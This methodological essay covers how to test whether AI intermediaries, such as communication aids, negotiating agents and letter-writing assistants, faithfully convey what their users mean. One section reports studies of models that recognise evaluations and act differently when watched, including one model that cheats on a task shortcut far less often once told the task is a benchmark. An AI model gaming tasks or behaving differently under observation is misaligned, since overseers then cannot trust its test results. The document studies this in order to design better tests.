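Small errors about individuals can become large ones when agents vote. Suppose 60 of 100 residents want a bus lane and 40 don't. If every agent casts the most common vote, the agents represent 60 people correctly, but the result is 100 to 0. The council would reach the right decision but not know that anyone had objected. Twins whose answers vary too little would also exaggerate the majority, though by less.

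A good deal in a negotiation may show only that the agent bargains well. Suppose Priya has an agent negotiate a job offer. She first divides 100 points by how much she cares about each term: 70 for working from home, 20 for salary and 10 for an early start. The average applicant would give 25, 60 and 15. One version of the agent has Priya's points and the other has the average applicant's. Neither version gets her the early start.

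| Agent | What it obtains | Value to Priya | Value to the average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the average applicant's points | Full salary request, half the days at home | 55 | 72.5 |
| Has Priya's points | Half the salary request, all the days at home | 80 | 55 |

By Priya's own scoring, telling the agent what she wanted gained her 25 points. A tester who scored both deals by what applicants usually want would conclude that her instructions had made the agent do worse. If her priorities had been ordinary, the two agents would have made much the same deal, so the test needs people who want something the agent wouldn't have guessed.

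## Which controls carry over to language model intermediaries

Some people who can't speak use a voice output communication aid, a device that turns the words or symbols they select into synthetic speech. Manufacturers have started to build language models into these aids. In *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025) argue that some ways of building them in resemble facilitated communication, because someone or something other than the user may prompt the message.

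They give two examples, both made with ChatGPT. In one, they typed only the other person's side of a chat and let ChatGPT write the aid user's replies. The other person complained about the rain and announced a pub crawl with a quiz. ChatGPT replied with sympathy about the weather and a question about whether the pubs had been picked. The chat reads naturally, but no aid user took part. In the other example, they gave ChatGPT a short profile of a woman from Mansfield who likes Marvel comics, McDonald's and Manchester City. Each time they typed "next", it produced another line of small talk in her name. These lines sound more personal, but a carer could have written the profile from guesses about her.

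Griffiths and colleagues made these chats to illustrate a risk, not to test a product. They don't claim that every aid that uses a language model would become "techno-FC". In a follow-up, *Expressing Authentic Voice within Co-Creative AI Partnerships*, Pease and Griffiths (2026) describe authorship as a balance between user and device that shifts with the needs of a conversation. They also note that people worried about simple word prediction when it was new.

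Conversation with an aid user is often a joint effort. In one exchange that Griffiths and colleagues reproduce, a therapist asks a child who a story is about, and the child selects "me". The therapist repeats the word, points to a photograph and asks who else is there, and the child selects "Mom". The therapist contributes a great deal, but both know which words are the child's. A listener who hears a complete sentence from a language model doesn't know which words were the user's, so the question of authorship remains.

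### Two differences from FC

A log of the model's inputs would show what the user contributed in both ChatGPT examples without an experiment, whereas nobody can log what a facilitator has overheard. The log would show that the user supplied nothing to the chat about the rain and only the word "next" to the small talk. If it recorded who wrote the profile, it would also show whether the facts about Mansfield and Manchester City came from the woman or from her carer.

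However, people may write differently when they know software is recording them. *I, Robot?* (2025), by Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, describes an experiment by its lead author, who has used communication aids for over a decade. He recorded his typed conversations for seven months, trained a language model on them, and used its suggestions for three months. While recording, he avoided swear words and certain jokes, and before training he removed expressions he did not want the model to produce by itself. The model therefore learned from a politer version of him. A tester who compared its suggestions with the log might find a close match and not notice that his dark humour was missing.

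The other difference is that many users can read a draft and correct it. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* describes Bradford Smith, a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who types through a brain-computer interface and used the chatbot Grok to draft answers to questions on X. Because Smith can type without Grok, he can reject a draft or write his own answer, which the FC users in the blinded tests mostly could not do.

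Not everyone who uses a communication aid can check its output. Zisk and Niemeijer (2025), in *Let's Look Before We Leap*, expect language models to help mainly literate people with severe motor disabilities, for whom checking a sentence is easier than typing it. Someone still learning to read could not tell whether the sentence was right. Zisk and Niemeijer, who work for a company that makes communication aids, add that people who use these aids already face unfair assumptions that their words are not their own.

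Testers can avoid adding to that burden by testing the software instead of asking each disabled person to prove authorship. But the tests have to include senders like the people who will use the software. A good result with office workers who type full sentences doesn't show that the same model can convey what a child means by two symbols.

### What each control can do

| Control | What it needs | Does a language model allow it? | What it would miss |
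|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | A fact that the mediator doesn't have and can't guess | Partly. The model must read the message, but the tester can withhold profiles, old emails and web search | Distortion of facts that do get through |
| Different cues | Context that suggests one message and a sender who means another | Yes | Errors unrelated to the context |
| Noise input | A replacement signal with the same length and form | Random letters work badly, but another sender's message works well | Errors of detail, if the sender's general topic still gets through |
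| Ablation | A version of the system with one part removed | Yes for profiles, memory and search, but not for the model itself | Expectations the model learned in training |
| Second mediator | Another mediator that makes different mistakes | Yes, but other models may share the first one's mistakes | Any mistake both make |
| Source comparison | A record of what the sender supplied | Yes | Anything the sender meant but didn't put into words, and any steering beforehand |
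| Endorsement | A sender who can understand the message and reject it by a route the model doesn't control | Yes for many literate users | Small distortions and opinions the model has influenced |

The test with different cues carries over best. Suppose the woman from Mansfield has lost interest in football, but her profile still lists Manchester City. She selects "football" and "bored". If the aid produces "Football's on tonight and I'm bored of waiting!", the enthusiasm came from the profile. The tester only has to edit the profile to run this test, whereas testers in FC needed screens or closed doors to give two partners different information.

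In a mismatched trial, like those for brain decoders, the tester replaces the person's message with a similar note by someone else and checks whether the output changes to match it. This works better than substituting random letters, because a model may respond to those by asking what they mean.

Source comparison needs little adaptation, but the tester has to look for losses as carefully as for additions. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) finds that telling a model to preserve a writer's voice prevents added flourishes better than it prevents the removal of contractions and first-person words. A user who sees no strange additions may therefore wrongly assume that the model removed nothing.

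Endorsement may be least reliable when the sender helped to make the mediator. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a project in which people helped to develop agents that represent their preferences, says in its full title that "participation may drive overtrust". The researcher planned to give an agent and its owner the same survey and compare their answers, which is a better check than asking the owner how well the agent represents her.

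Pease and Griffiths call for new measures of whether people feel they have expressed themselves authentically, and Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, agree that existing measures capture poorly what aid users want. Such a measure would show whether users value an aid but not where a message came from, since people in the writing experiments often felt in control of text that the assistant had influenced.

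### What software makes easier

If memory is off, the tester can start every trial with an identical copy of a language model that retains nothing from the previous trial. She can then change one word of the sender's note and keep everything else the same. A human facilitator can't repeat a session that exactly, because she can't forget a word she has seen and may learn from one trial how to do better on the next.

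Suppose a user selects "Thursday" and "no", and the model writes, "I can't come on Thursday because I have a hospital appointment." The tester can run the same two words a hundred times. If some drafts mention a hospital, some a dentist and some a family visit, the model invented the reasons. If every draft mentions the hospital, the tester can remove the user's calendar and run the test again. If the hospital then disappears from the drafts, the calendar was the source, and the user may not have wanted to reveal the appointment.

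Exact repetition can look like new evidence when it isn't. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a test in which a model saw the four possible answers to a legal question, in eight random orders, but not the question. Random guessing would get at least five of the eight trials right only 2.7% of the time. But with the model's randomness turned off, a repeated order produced a repeated answer, so the trials were not quite independent.

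In that study, a model given only the input, without the part that is supposed to matter, still chose correctly all eight times for 1,419 unseen questions. Chance would have produced fewer than one such question. The input-only baseline is therefore worth measuring even when guessing seems unlikely to work.

### Information the model has to see

In a test of facilitated communication (FC), the facilitator can support a person's hand without knowing which word the person is trying to spell, but a language model has to read a note to turn it into a letter. The tester can withhold only other information from the model, such as the sender's past emails, and can do little about what the model learned in training.

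Copying also makes a blinded test easy to pass. If the sender types "Dr Okafor, Thursday, 4.40" and these details appear in the letter, they almost certainly came from her. This shows that the model can copy a name and a time, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle a hesitant refusal or an opinion it would not have predicted.

Blinding is more useful when the sender supplies very little. Weinberg and colleagues describe earlier systems that expand a few keywords or abbreviations into whole sentences. A tester could show the user a picture of a burst pipe, ask her why she was late, and let her choose two keywords. Judges who have not seen the picture would then read the system's sentence and say what happened. If they answer "a burst pipe", the system has conveyed a point that the model could only have got from her keywords. If she chose "water" and "late" and the judges read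 about a swimming lesson, the model has filled in a reason she did not mean.

### When two models agree

In the Australian abuse case, officials learned something by bringing in a facilitator who did not know the woman. A second copy of the same language model would be much less useful, because it has the same training and tends to misread a note in the same way. It would also be a poor judge of the first copy's work.

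A model from another company may not be independent either. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, which the students had revised themselves in 2021. The students' changes were small and varied in direction, while all three models made larger changes that moved the essays the same way.

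The models also changed meanings when they were supposed to correct only grammar. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed this reason, stating that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but still concluded that America wasn't ready.

Abdulhai and colleagues measured the direction of change with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that software uses to represent a text's meaning. Embeddings also reflect style, so a shared direction doesn't prove that the models made the same mistakes, but it is still a good reason not to count their agreement as independent confirmation.

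The problem is worse when two models tend to misrepresent the same letters. Suppose each model misrepresents 10% of letters. If their errors were independent, both would misrepresent the same letter only 1% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, this would happen 6.4% of the time, and checking only for disagreement would miss most of the first model's errors. A slower message that the sender types without AI is a better second channel, even if she can type only the most important word.

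### Intentions that change along the way

Most of these controls assume that the sender knows what she wants to say before the mediator gets involved. Griffiths and colleagues point out that a child learning language through an aid may not have a finished thought to express, particularly when the subject is an opinion. The child needs time and experience to form the thought, and time to choose the words.

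Adults also change their minds, especially when an agent deals with someone else on their behalf. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) gives the example of Pine AI, a service that handles telephone disputes over bills and subscriptions. The customer may brief the agent, answer its questions and hear about progress while the dispute continues. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests this in 1,764 paired scenarios with simulated customers. Each customer sets limits on what the agent may accept alone and what it must ask about, and in 30% of situations the customer tightens them partway through. An agent that kept following the original instruction would then misrepresent the customer's current wishes.

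If a customer's wishes change along the way, a tester can record them privately at several points and compare each of the agent's actions with the latest record. This works when new information, such as a higher bill than she expected, has changed her mind. It doesn't show whether the agent steered her by the way it presented the bill.

To test for steering, researchers need a comparison group. They could take 200 people undecided about a question and randomly assign half to discuss it with the assistant. The others would spend the same time with a printed list of neutral questions. Everyone would then record an opinion privately. If the groups' opinions differed by more than chance would explain, the assistant had influenced the opinions people formed. The experiment could not identify which individuals the assistant had influenced, and nobody could say what any of them would otherwise have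 thought.

### When a model recognises a test

An assistant that carefully conveys messages during a test may be less careful with an ordinary email, if it can tell the two apart. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before their release, presents evidence in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found some of these properties weakening faster than they had expected.

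Some of the evidence concerns whether models recognize tests. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chinese models have also shown this ability. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they had come close to their US counterparts within a few months, and that DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted that a scenario was probably fictional.

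A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it normally would. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this evaluation invariance. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal signs linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. But cheema found little in Anthropic's report about how those choices differed from what the model would have done otherwise.

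A small experiment suggests the difference can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the experiment measured cheating on one task, not whether a model conveys what people mean.

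A model that recognises a test still has to use the sender's note to get her message right, so a good score shows that it can. But the score may overstate how carefully the model reads notes in everyday use. To estimate this effect, a tester could run the same messages with and without a statement that they are part of a test. If the scores differ, the ones without the statement are the better guide to everyday use. If they are the same, the model may behave the same way whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognised the test both times.

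### Testing with paired senders

The most useful test for a language model would let it read every message but prevent it from succeeding by guessing. Pairs of senders who share a context and want opposite things make this possible. Suppose a council proposes to close the road outside a school to cars on school mornings, and parents use an AI assistant to write to the council. The test could work like this:

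1. The tester asks each parent privately, before any AI is involved, whether they support or oppose the closure, how sure they are and why. Parents who are unsure don't take part.
2. She pairs each supporter with an opponent and writes one context file for both. It contains the council's proposal and only those facts that are true of both parents.
3. Each parent writes a note of up to 15 words. A fresh copy of the assistant receives the file and the note and writes a letter, which the parent doesn't edit.
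4. Three judges read each letter without seeing the note or the recorded opinion. They choose "supports", "opposes" or "unclear", and at least two must agree. Different judges read the two letters from a pair.
5. A letter is right if the judges' verdict matches the opinion the parent recorded at the start. An unclear letter counts as wrong.

If the assistant ignores the notes, both letters in a pair come from the same guess. Let s be the probability that judges read such a letter as supporting the closure, and o the probability that they read it as opposing. These can't add up to more than 1, so

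average share right = (s + o) ÷ 2 ≤ ½

An assistant that always assumes parents support the closure will get every supporter right and every opponent wrong, averaging 50%, the same as random guessing. Neither a stronger prior nor a judge who tends to see support can raise that score.

*Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) demonstrates the same principle with models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers paired pictures with opposite correct answers, then replaced them with grey images. The five models that followed the required answer format scored exactly 50% and never got both members of a pair right. With the real pictures and no hints, LLaVA improved by only 3.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance, while Qwen2 improved by 35.7 points.

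That study also shows why the tester should compare an assistant's score with 50%, not with its score when it receives no note. Without a picture, GPT-4o often failed to answer in the required format, which counted as wrong. It scored 65.6 points higher with pictures, but part of that gain came from following the format more often. An assistant without a note might ask the parent for an opinion instead of writing a letter. It would then score zero, and almost any letter it wrote with a note would seem to show a large gain.

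The "unclear" option matters because AI may blur opinions as well as reverse them. In an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues with 100 people, essays by heavy AI users were nearly 70% more likely to be neutral on whether money leads to happiness. The participants chose how heavily to use the AI, so people without firm opinions may have relied on it more. Without an "unclear" option, judges would have to guess a side for every neutral letter, and their correct guesses would count as successful communication.

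### How many pairs, and what counts as a pass

Scoring by pairs also makes the significance calculation simple. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026), which tests whether models can picture an object with each of two colours or patterns, likewise requires agreement from two of three judges and success on both members of a pair. For the parents' letters, the tester should count the pairs with both letters wrong as well. If the assistant ignores the notes, the probabilities are:

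both right = s × o

both wrong = (1 − s) × (1 − o) = s × o + (1 − s − o)

The last bracket is never negative, so pairs with both letters wrong should be at least as common as pairs with both right. A clear excess of pairs with both right is therefore evidence that the assistant used the notes.

Forty pairs would be enough for a first test. Suppose the weakest assistant worth detecting conveys 90% of supporters' opinions and 40% of opponents'. With 40 pairs, the tester would have about a 91% chance of getting a significant result at the usual 5% level. With fewer, the tester might miss an assistant that uses the notes but leans strongly towards support.

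Imagine that the judges find no letter unclear and the results are as follows:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both letters right | 22 |
| Only the supporter's letter right | 14 |
| Only the opponent's letter right | 1 |
| Both letters wrong | 3 |

The 15 pairs with one letter right could come from a lucky or biased guess, so the calculation leaves them out. That leaves 25 pairs, 22 of them with both letters right. If the assistant had ignored the notes, the probability of a result at least this good would be no more than

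(2,300 + 300 + 25 + 1) ÷ 2²⁵ ≈ 0.00008

The four numbers on top are the numbers of ways to choose 22, 23, 24 and 25 pairs out of 25. The assistant almost certainly used the notes.

It did not use them well enough for a consultation. The judges read 36 of the 40 supporters' letters correctly but only 23 of the 40 opponents', so 17 parents who opposed the closure would have appeared to support it. Each letter conveyed about 0.2 of a possible 1 bit of information about the parent's position. The overall score of 74% does not show how unevenly the errors fell or how little information the letters conveyed.

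Some of those errors might be the parents' fault. A note reading "traffic there is awful, think of the children" could come from a parent on either side. Other judges should therefore read the notes without the letters. If they identify 78 of the 80 opinions correctly, the notes were clear and the assistant caused most of the errors. If they identify only 60, the notes were too vague, and the assistant would have served the parents better by asking a question before writing.

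Generating ten letters from each note would cost less than recruiting more parents and would show how consistent the assistant is, but it would not turn 40 pairs into 400 independent ones. If results from the same pair had a correlation of 0.6, the 400 sets of letters would provide about as much information as 63 separate pairs (400 ÷ 6.4).

A letter can also state the right position for the wrong reason. To test for this, the tester can pair two opponents, one worried about getting a disabled child to the gate and the other about losing customers at a nearby shop. The judges would choose between the two reasons, and an assistant that ignored the notes would again be right at most half the time on average. The context file must leave out both the child and the shop, because either would give the answer away.
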